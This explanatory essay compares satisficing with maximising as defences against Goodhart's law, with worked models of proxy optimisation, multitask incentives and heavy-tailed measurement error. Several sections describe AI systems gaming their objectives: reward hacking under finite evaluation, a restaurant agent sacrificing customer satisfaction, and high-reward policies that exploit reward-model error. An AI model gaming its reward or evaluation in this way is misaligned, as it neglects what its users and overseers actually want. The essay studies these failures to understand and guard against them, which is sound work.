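# Satisficing versus maximising as a defence against Goodhart's law in systems with several metrics

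## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the idea of good enough

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. It began in economics as a description of how people make decisions. It has since become a candidate defence against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. For example, a university faces this problem when it judges a department by the number of papers it publishes each year.

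The university wants the department to have sound research, decent teaching, doctoral students who finish, and colleagues who help one another with half-formed ideas. These goals make up the true objective, which is what people actually want and is usually too complex to measure in full. The number of papers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. It isn't a bad proxy. Before anyone pays attention to the count, departments that do good work probably publish more than those that don't, which is why an administrator would pick it.

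Suppose that the head of department is a maximiser, an agent that searches for the option with the highest score. The head can raise the count by splitting one study into three articles, moving staff time out of seminars, or steering young researchers away from questions that might take five years and come to nothing. None of this requires bad faith. Seminars and slow questions are unmentioned features, things that matter to the true objective but that the proxy does not measure, so taking time from them lowers the count least.

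A satisficer accepts any option whose scores reach set thresholds. A head of department who satisfices might decide that 40 papers a year is enough, that student ratings should average at least 4 out of 5, and that most doctoral students should finish on time. Once a plan reaches all these thresholds, the head stops looking for one that would produce more papers. Staff can then spend the remaining time on work that nobody measures, though the thresholds don't ensure that they will.

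### Where the law comes from

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England in the 1970s. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) examined the system of monetary control that Britain adopted in 1971 and called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The text dates from a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, where he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

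Central banks could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for some measure of the money supply. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to pick whichever measure had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes up to then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust would have damaged them anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This comparison lay behind his remark, which he describes as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He had not expected anyone to use it seriously.

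The best-known wording came two decades later from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, which discusses the audit of teaching, research and administration in British universities, a setting close to the department above. She wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo connect this sentence with examination results in *Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's own claim is weaker and easier to defend, because he wrote only of a tendency. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi point to formal work that separates cases in which optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases in which it does harm.

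### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the failures by mechanism. They describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and who therefore permits only states of the world in which M reaches some cut-off c. The cut-off creates selection pressure, which is how far choosing by the proxy moves outcomes from what they would otherwise have been.

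In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Choosing the highest values of M selects partly for G and partly for noise, so on average the chosen cases have a lower G than their M suggests. A department that hires the applicant with the most papers will usually get a good researcher who also had a lucky run. Any inexact measure has this flaw. It may explain part of what Goodhart saw, because a central bank that picks the measure with the steadiest record will sometimes pick one that was steady by chance.

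The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. For example, wind gauges can read too low in winds above their design limits, so a relationship between readings and storm damage that held in ordinary weather can fail in a gale.

Causal failures come from the regulator's own intervention. A planner may use an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills, but enough windmills in one area change the wind and make the model inaccurate. Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones in such cases, which is a small argument for stopping early.

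The adversarial variant requires other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analysed a case in which a statistician fits a linear model to honest historical data and publishes it, say to score loan applicants. New applicants then alter their inputs to raise their scores, and where all inputs cost the same to alter, they most alter those with the largest coefficients. If shifting an input by an amount a costs ca²/2, each applicant shifts it by its coefficient divided by c, and the predictions are too high by the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract that surplus and recover accurate predictions. The applicants still pay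 for alterations that gain them nothing, because anyone who stopped alone would score lower.

The regulator in Manheim and Garrabrant's basic set-up applies a cut-off instead of seeking a maximum, yet Goodhart effects still arise. A threshold therefore also creates selection pressure, and the amount depends on where it is set. A department that would have published 38 papers anyway hardly changes under a threshold of 40, but under a threshold of 90 its head will do nearly everything a maximiser would. People can also game a cut-off, as some schools and hospitals with public targets have done.

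### Simon's satisficer

The idea of stopping at good enough is older than Goodhart's remark and comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day modelled a decision-maker who can rank every outcome and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a simpler procedure.

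One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller sets an acceptable price, $15,000 in the paper, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this threshold an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology. The threshold counts offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, although the second is better. Simon gave several reasons for accepting this. The seller may never have both offers at once, and where extra money adds less and less satisfaction, a pass-or-fail score may be a fair approximation to a finer one.

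The aspiration level also changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, though a persistent searcher may widen the search before lowering the level. Simon called this a "vague principle". Some option eventually meets a falling level, while a rising level reduces the number of passing options until hardly more than one remains. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a 1956 paper, where he described an organism that follows a path satisfying all of its needs at some specified level.

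### Two reasons to stop early

Simon's reason was that search and calculation take resources. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* summarises his view that information about alternatives is expensive and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. He roughly tested this on two middlegame chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but a player looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one could choose after examining fewer than 100. Similarly, the house seller would need virtually complete information about the probabilities of all later offers to compute the best acceptance price for each day, but could instead start high and adjust the price as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

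As a defence against Goodhart's law, satisficing rests on a different reason, which is that the measure is faulty. More computing power strengthens this reason, although it weakens Simon's, which is that search takes effort. A head of department who could compare every possible plan without effort would, on Simon's reasoning, have little excuse for stopping at 40 papers. But if the publication count is a bad proxy, the same head has more reason to stop, because such a thorough search is likely to turn up plans in which the count is a very poor guide to the quality of the work. Evidence that people satisfice, or that they save effort by it, therefore doesn't show whether satisficing protects anything that the metrics miss.

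Raising the aspiration level when good options come easily makes sense if search costs are the only problem, but it is dangerous when the measure is faulty. A department that easily reaches 40 papers raises its target to 50 and then to 60. Each increase adds selection pressure, and the head gradually becomes a maximiser. A threshold meant to guard against a bad proxy needs to be based on something other than past success in meeting it.

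In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision-makers can look for the optimum in a simplified world or for something satisfactory in a more realistic one, and he thought neither approach was better in general. The head who maximises publications finds the optimum for a simplified world in which only papers matter.

### Several metrics at once

"Maximise" has a plain meaning with one metric but not with two. Suppose that one applicant for a post has 12 papers and a teaching score of 3.0, and another has 6 papers and a score of 4.5. To say which is better overall, the head must decide how many papers a teaching point is worth, because the figures don't determine it. The first applicant wins if the answer is less than four, and the second wins if it is more. Simon made the same point about a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, which may have no common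 denominator. Economists usually dealt with this by imposing a complete ordering on such combinations. Simon objected that the person choosing generally does not have the weights to do so.

Setting a threshold for each metric avoids having to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Simon gave each score Vᵢ a level kᵢ and counted an outcome as satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. If an option could lead to several outcomes, all of them had to be satisfactory. With levels of 5 papers and 3.5 for teaching, the second applicant passes and the first fails, and the first would still fail with thirty more papers. This matters for Goodhart's law because a surplus on an easily inflated metric cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

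Someone still has to choose the levels, which is as much a value judgement as choosing weights. The levels may be so high that nobody passes or so low that dozens do, and Simon acknowledged that his rule guarantees neither a solution nor a unique one. When many options pass, the choice between them depends on something other than the thresholds, perhaps chance or the order in which the options turn up. A head who picks the passing applicant with the most papers is maximising again, though within a smaller pool.

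### Three senses of stability

An agent that satisfices today may not do so for long. "Stability" can mean three things here, and an agent may be stable in one sense but not in another.

A single agent that acts over many steps is stable over long runs if it keeps all its metrics within acceptable levels and does not drift into maximising one of them. A department might meet every standard in its first year but have neglected teaching by its tenth because nobody looked at anything except papers.

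Whether an agent can keep satisficing can depend on how other agents behave. If neighbouring departments maximise and the university allocates posts by rank, a department that stops at 40 papers may lose staff until it copies its neighbours or closes. Satisficers that deal only with one another could settle into an arrangement that suits them all, but they also risk settling into one that is merely tolerable.

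Stability under self-modification concerns agents that can rewrite their own decision rule or build a successor. Software is the main candidate, but a head of department who appoints the next head is in a similar position. A threshold of 40 papers does not rule out the head appointing a ruthless maximiser, who may look like the safest choice if the aim is to be sure of reaching 40.

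## How maximising a proxy drives unmeasured goods down

A head of department who maximises the number of papers takes time from seminars, which the metric doesn't count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows, in a simple model of a world with limited resources, that if the maximiser eventually settles in one state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends at the lowest value it can take. The paper is about AI systems with incomplete goals, but the mathematics isn't specific to machines. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) treats the result as a model of metrics in general, from school test scores to gross domestic product.

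### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters to the true objective. For the department, the features might be the number of papers, the quality of teaching and the originality of the research. Each feature has a lower bound. Originality, for instance, cannot fall below zero.

Resources limit which states are possible. A cost function gives each state a cost, which rises whenever any feature rises. The feasible set contains every state that fits the budget and respects the lower bounds. True utility represents the true objective and scores each state on all its features, while the proxy scores it on only some of them. Each score rises whenever a feature it depends on rises. All three functions are continuous, so tiny changes in a state cause only tiny changes in its cost and scores.

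A maximiser moves through the feasible set so that the proxy approaches its maximum over that set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the path it takes, so their result doesn't depend on the search method.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds

Suppose that the maximiser settles at some state and that originality, which the proxy leaves out, is still above its lower bound there.

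1. Reduce originality slightly, without reaching the bound. The cost falls, because cost depends on every feature.
2. The proxy stays where it was, because it does not depend on originality.
3. Spend the saving on papers, which the proxy does register. Since cost is continuous, some small increase in papers fits within the saving.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than the old one.

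The old state therefore did not have the highest feasible proxy score, and the maximiser would not stop there. The same argument applies to every other feature the proxy omits, so all of them must be at their lower bounds when the proxy is at its maximum.

The proof holds however much originality is lost for each extra paper, because a maximiser will give up a great deal of originality for even a fraction of a paper. But it depends on the assumption that cutting originality always frees resources for producing papers. In a real department, some seminars produce ideas that later become papers, and a head who maximises papers would keep those seminars. The theorem therefore applies only to things that compete with the proxy for resources, which in most organisations means many things but not all.

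The proof also covers proxies that look different from a partial list. Suppose a university cares only about originality and counts papers because the number of papers has correlated with originality in the past. The proof still applies because it doesn't assume that papers are good in themselves. Neth takes this as one explanation of why correlations disappear when a proxy becomes a target, the pattern Goodhart noticed in monetary statistics.

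However, reaching the lower bound isn't always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y share a budget of x + y ≤ 5, and true utility is x + 2y. If the lower bounds are zero, maximising y alone gives x = 0 and y = 5. This state also maximises true utility, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget. So the theorem alone does not show that maximising a proxy does harm.

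### A worked example with two features

Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before. True utility is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Each extra unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last, so the best state has equal amounts of both. Setting x = y gives 2ˣ = 10, so each feature is about 3.32 and the total is 6.64. The maximiser of happiness instead reduces beauty to zero. That still uses one unit of the budget, since 2⁰ = 1, and leaves 2ˣ = 19. Happiness and the total are then both about 4.25.

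Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the budget's 20 units. One route to the proxy's maximum looks like this.

| State | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare budget spent on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

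The proxy rises at every step. True utility rises at first, because using the spare budget takes nothing from other goods, and then falls. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness and giving up the last adds 0.08, but the maximiser makes both trades. An agent that wanted only 3 units of each would have stayed at the start.

If the maximiser starts at (2, 2) instead, it ends slightly better off. That point is worth only 4 and uses only 8 of the 20 units of budget, so the maximiser can use the other 12 before it sacrifices anything. It ends at the same corner, which is worth 4.25.

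Neth distinguishes two losses. The ideal proxy loss is the gap in utility between the best feasible state and the proxy's maximum, about 2.4 here from either starting state. It is also the most utility anyone should give up to discover the true objective and maximise that instead. The actual proxy loss is the drop in utility from the starting state to the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

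### When the end is worse than the beginning

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a general condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy does harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness. It concerns the set of states that fit the budget and have at least a chosen level of utility, ignoring the lower bounds. Whatever level is chosen, this set must include its own boundary and have a limited extent in every direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must either exceed the budget or bring utility below the chosen level.

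They proved that Compactness is equivalent to this claim: for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, maximising the proxy eventually takes true utility to that level or lower, provided some unmentioned feature has a low enough lower bound. The happiness example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10, the maximiser would end with happiness of about 4.32 and a total of about −5.68.

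This happens because the trades keep getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by what it adds to the cost. At the state (4, 2) in the table, beauty has four times the sensitivity of happiness, so a small part of the budget would add about four times as much utility if the maximiser spent it on beauty instead. At (4.25, 0) the ratio is 19. They show that, under two further technical conditions, Compactness follows whenever each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

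Neth thinks that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because of the proviso about lower bounds. With beauty's actual lower bound of zero, Compactness holds, but the world that starts at (2, 2) still gains. How much this matters depends on how low the feature can go. The number of seminars can't fall below zero, but trust between colleagues can turn into open hostility, which is much worse than no trust.

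In a second example from Neth, Compactness holds and the state that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility. The budget is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Increasing x now uses so much of the budget, and adds so little to true utility, that both the proxy and true utility are highest when x is zero.

Compactness is too strong because no utility function with a worst possible value can satisfy it. Neth applies an S-shaped function to the total x + y, which keeps every score between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The maximiser of happiness still ends in the same corner, but Compactness now fails. Compactness depends on whether things can get infinitely bad, which has little to do with why the head of department should keep some seminars.

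Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. The theorem shows that all unmentioned features are at their lower bounds when the proxy is at its maximum, so under Minimal Balance that state cannot be the best. This proves that maximising the proxy leads to a worse state than the best feasible one, but not that it leads to a worse state than the starting one. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance whether it starts from (2, 2) or (3, 3), because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

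Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. In the example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so the start at (3, 3), worth 6, satisfies Actual Balance, but the start at (2, 2), worth 4, does not.

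Both conditions assume less about the true objective than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best. People can therefore use either condition even if they doubt that anyone can put a number on the value of research.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it more or less states that losing a certain feature would be worse than the status quo. But the theorem shows that the maximiser will drive the feature that low, so what remains is to judge whether the loss would be worse, which people can often do in a particular case. Neth's example is a department that publishes more and more variations of the same paper. It may gain by letting the significance of each paper slip a little, but if its papers now have some significance, plausibly no number of wholly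 insignificant ones would make up for losing it. A department with almost no research to lose is more like the start at (2, 2), and might benefit from a crude publication target.

### Proxies that mention everything

Adding the missing features to the proxy may not protect them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that rise with every feature people care about but weigh those features differently from how people do. Maximising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which no feature can rise unless another falls. But for every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some proxy of this kind leads there. In the paper's example, an AI agent managing a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

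As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, this result shows that bad proxies exist, not that they are likely. The happiness example gives some idea of how wrong the weights must be for a proxy to be bad. If the proxy weighs happiness three times as heavily as beauty, the maximiser ends at about (3.91, 2.32), worth 6.23, which is only 0.41 short of the best state and better than the start at (3, 3). Beauty falls to zero only when the proxy weighs happiness at least 19 times as heavily. In this example, including a feature with a poor weight is far better than leaving it out, though the outcome could be worse with a feasible set of another shape.

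### A long run of unknown length

The theorem describes the state where a maximiser settles. How fast the maximiser gets there can't be derived without further assumptions about the route. True utility may fall from the first step, or rise for a long time before it falls. Neth acknowledges this limit, citing Keynes's complaint that in the long run we are all dead, but adds that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails.

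Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the delay with a system that recommends content online. Its designers want to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. This sum is the true utility, and the budget limits the sum of the four squares to 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the proxy is a plain sum, its maximum has about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair of features that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried as a proxy also ended in a loss.

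That simulation counts optimiser steps, which do not correspond to any particular number of weeks or years. A head of department could not use it to predict whether a publication target would become harmful in its third year or its thirtieth. Neth's suggested remedies, such as stopping once things get worse, depend on somebody noticing the decline. The model also leaves out chance and other people, either of which could interrupt the process or speed it up.

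### An employee with two tasks

Economists had reached a similar result thirty years earlier, and theirs does not depend on a long run of optimisation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why many employees receive a fixed wage even where good measures of their results exist. Existing theory suggested that employers should reward those results. Their opening example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

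In their model, an employee divides attention between tasks, and the personal burden of working depends only on the total amount of attention. The employee works willingly up to some number of hours and needs a bonus only to work longer.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 8 hours a day, and working t hours makes the teacher worse off by ½(t − 8)². The teacher spends r hours on reasoning, which nobody can measure, and b hours on basic skills, which a test measures accurately. The value to the school is 10√(rb), so an education that lacks either is worth nothing.

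On a fixed salary, the teacher works 8 hours and has no preference about how to divide them. The school asks for 4 hours each of basic skills and reasoning, and the result is worth 40. The school then adds a bonus of p for each hour of basic skills. An hour of reasoning is just as tiring but earns nothing extra, so the teacher spends no time on it (r = 0) and chooses b to maximise pb − ½(b − 8)², which gives b = 8 + p. With a bonus of 2, the teacher works 10 hours instead of 8, and the education is worth nothing. A bonus of 0.01 also reduces its value to zero, because any bonus, however small, leads the teacher to spend all the time on basic skills.

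Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous or attends to detail. If the unmeasured part is essential and the builder does some work willingly, the best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed sum with no reward for punctuality. This holds even if the builder does not mind financial risk, so the result does not depend on the usual explanation for weak incentives, which is that they protect employees from bad luck.

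Such a complete collapse depends on the two tasks competing hour for hour. Suppose each extra hour on basic skills takes only a fraction k of an hour from reasoning. If an hour of basic skills is worth v to the school and an hour of reasoning is worth w, one more hour of basic skills brings a net gain of v − kw. With a bonus of p per hour, the teacher adds hours until the last one costs p in effort. The school should raise the bonus until p = v − kw, because beyond that point an extra hour costs the teacher more in effort than the school gains.

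If v and w are both 10, the best bonus is 10 when the tasks don't compete, 5 when k is ½, and zero when k is 1. If reasoning is worth 20 an hour, the best bonus is zero when k is ½. If teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, k is negative and the bonus should exceed 10. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for perfect measurement, and noise in the test lowers the bonus further when the teacher dislikes risk. The best strength for an incentive therefore depends on what it draws effort away from, however good the measure is.

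Holmstrom and Milgrom also compared the model with how firms behave. Piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often check quality carefully. Managers of fast-food restaurants that the chain owns typically receive no explicit reward for sales or profit, while franchisees of the same chains keep at least 90% of their sales. The theory explains this difference by ownership, because a franchisee profits from looking after the restaurant's long-term value and so needs a strong incentive to sell, whereas a salaried manager with the same incentive might let the restaurant run down. These patterns are consistent with the model but don't test it, since firms differ in many other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation for the builder's contract, that owners often change the design halfway through and would void any deadline.

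### Agents that partly share the goal

The teacher who willingly works 8 hours has some motivation apart from the bonus, while the maximiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is motivated only by the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026) connect the two cases in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which models how developers evaluate AI systems. In their model, a fraction λ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from the true objective. For any λ between 0 and 1, the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than is optimal, at least in the standard case where every quality is equally hard to produce and receives some effort.

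The shortfall varies greatly with λ. For example, an agent might divide its effort between two equally valuable qualities, one measured and one not, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50:50. If the evaluation supplies half of the agent's motivation, the split becomes 80:20 and total quality drops by only about 5%. If it supplies nine-tenths, the split becomes 99:1 and total quality drops by about 23%. So an agent that shares some of the true objective doesn't drive the unmeasured quality to its lower bound, though it may come close.

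Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable, but they also assume that the agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of this form, which is open to doubt. They report no experiments, and they accept that effort on a measured quality sometimes improves an unmeasured one, which would shrink the shortfall.

Their other result concerns the number of unmentioned features. An agent with several software tools may misuse any one of them, and may also combine any two badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If a fixed share of these pairs matters, developers who double their checks each time the number of tools doubles will cover a shrinking part of what can go wrong.

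## How measurement error turns more optimisation into worse results

A proxy can cover everything that matters and still measure it inaccurately. Suppose a head of department is hiring one researcher and scores each applicant on the quality of their past work. Referees judge that work imperfectly, so each score is the applicant's true quality plus an error. The score leaves nothing out and nobody games it. Whether the head should hire the applicant with the highest score depends mostly on how often very large errors occur.

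### When half of every gain is real

Suppose an applicant's score is M = G + ξ, where G is true quality and ξ is error, the regressional case in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. G and ξ are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the applicant scores 3, the expected values of quality and error add up to 3. They are also equal, because G and ξ have the same distribution, so the expected quality is 1.5. The same reasoning gives an expected quality of m/2 for any score m, so expected quality rises by half of any gain in the score.

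The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the top scorer among 100 applicants has an average score of about 3.55 and an expected quality of about 1.77. A head who could see quality directly would hire someone with an expected quality of 2.51. The error therefore lowers the expected quality of the hire by 0.73, but hiring the top scorer is still much better than hiring at random, which gives an expected quality of 0.

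When true quality G and error ξ have different variances, the real share of a gain is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), a formula Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the error has nine times the variance of true quality, only a tenth of the gain is real. The head should still pick the top scorer, because a higher score still predicts higher quality, but should expect the new colleague to be less impressive than the score. Settling for a satisfactory score would save interviewing time but lower the expected quality of the hire.

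### A measure of selection pressure

Picking the best of 100 applicants and training a computer program are very different activities, and comparing them requires a common measure of how hard each one selects. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base distribution, the spread of actions or outcomes that would occur without optimisation. If an outcome x has probability Q(x) in the base distribution and P(x) after selection, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of

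P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

This is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection made its results more likely, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when selection leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The divergence has a simple formula when a chooser takes the best of n draws:

1. Describe each draw by u, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. Without selection, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
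2. For the best draw to lie at u, the other n − 1 must fall below u, and any of the n could be the best. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of u by nuⁿ⁻¹.
3. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n.
4. The divergence is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n.

Applied to the department with equal variances, this gives the following figures.

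| Applicants | Selection pressure (nats) | Expected top score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Each tenfold increase in applicants eventually adds about 2.3 nats and buys less quality than the one before. But quality never falls.

### Why the tails decide

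Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. An error above 3 standard deviations occurs about once in 740 draws, and one above 6 about once in a billion. Under a power law whose density falls as x^−3.5, doubling a threshold makes errors above it only about 5.7 times rarer, however high the threshold already was. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

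*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much depends on this. In one of its cases, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. In the worked example here, the errors are at least 0.1 and follow the power law above. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.89, which most administrators would consider high. The table gives the average true value of the options that score above a cut-off.

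| Cut-off on the score | Share of options above it | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 1.05 | 11% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 in 730 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 88,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1 in 31 million | 0.50 |

A stricter cut-off removes poor options up to a point, but beyond that it selects for large measurement errors. True values range from 0 to 1, so to pass a cut-off of 10 the best option needs an error of at least 9 and the worst needs at least 10, and the best is only 1.3 times as likely to get the error it needs. With a cut-off of 100, the two are almost equally likely to pass, so the options that pass are barely better than a random sample and the benefit of the earlier selection is lost.

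El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the error instead follows an exponential distribution, true value rises and then stays level. If true value also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the error has the thinner tail, the score becomes a better guide near the top. The symmetry argument for the applicants helps explain this, because it doesn't depend on a normal distribution. Whenever true value and error are independent and share a distribution with a finite mean, half of a gain is real, however heavy the tails. Large errors do harm when they are more common than equally large differences in true value.

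El-Mhamdi and Hoang also roughly estimate how selective one can safely be when the error is heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.99, choosing fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are only orders of magnitude. In the worked example, the same rule would set the limit at the top 52%, but average true value keeps rising until selection narrows to about the top 11%.

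A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests where heavy tails might come from. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random versions of the program, the proxy and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986, although 56,539 was available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence, but it shows how a small mistake can lead to extreme errors when a program changes its own surroundings.

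### Errors that depend on the true value

The cases so far assume that the error is independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has its heaviest tail where true value is lowest. Increasing the score then lowers true value without limit. Checking the error's average and typical size would not reveal the problem.

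In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) looked further at dependent errors and distinguished a fading correlation from a falling true value. Among the highest-scoring applicants in the normal case, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero because their scores hardly differ, yet their quality keeps rising. They call this benign. They call the effect weak if true value stays short of its maximum, and strong if true value falls to its minimum. The power-law example is weak by this definition, although the 2024 paper called it strong because the correlation turns negative among the top scorers.

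They found that when true value and error are both normal and true value varies more, the effect remains benign whether or not the two are related. But in a heavy-tailed example where large errors tend to accompany low true values, optimising the score pushed true value to its minimum, and did so faster when the error's tail was lighter. So heavier tails are not always worse, and knowing the error's tail may not be enough without also knowing how the errors relate to true value.

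Heavy tails also make the divergence unreliable as a safety limit. Language model developers often penalise divergence from a base model so that training doesn't move the model too far from familiar behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence. When only the error is heavy-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the base model.

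A policy can raise its average score a lot while barely diverging from ordinary behaviour if it does something extreme very rarely. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^−2.5, so a score above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats. Taking the better of two ordinary draws gives a divergence of 0.19 nats.

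Kwa and colleagues proved only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. They also examined two reward models, programs that predict which answers people will prefer, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found an input that, if used 1% of the time, would have raised average reward by only 0.026 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. Their positive results for light tails assume that error and true value are independent, but they say this seems not to hold in practice. They also modelled optimisation as accepting anything above a cut-off, as a satisficer might, and this also failed under heavy-tailed error as the cut-off rose.

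### Shopping with the wrong weights

Errors can also affect how much a proxy values each good, as with Cross and colleagues' restaurant agent. Imagine an agent that shops for a household and spends a fraction fⱼ of the budget on each good j. Apart from a constant that depends on prices and income, the household's utility is the sum of cⱼ log fⱼ, where the true weights cⱼ add up to 1. The best plan spends a fraction cⱼ on good j. An agent that believes the weights are ĉⱼ spends ĉⱼ instead, and the household loses

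Σ cⱼ log(cⱼ/ĉⱼ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true weights from the estimated ones. It measures the loss from mistaken values, whereas the same kind of divergence was used earlier to measure selection pressure on actions.

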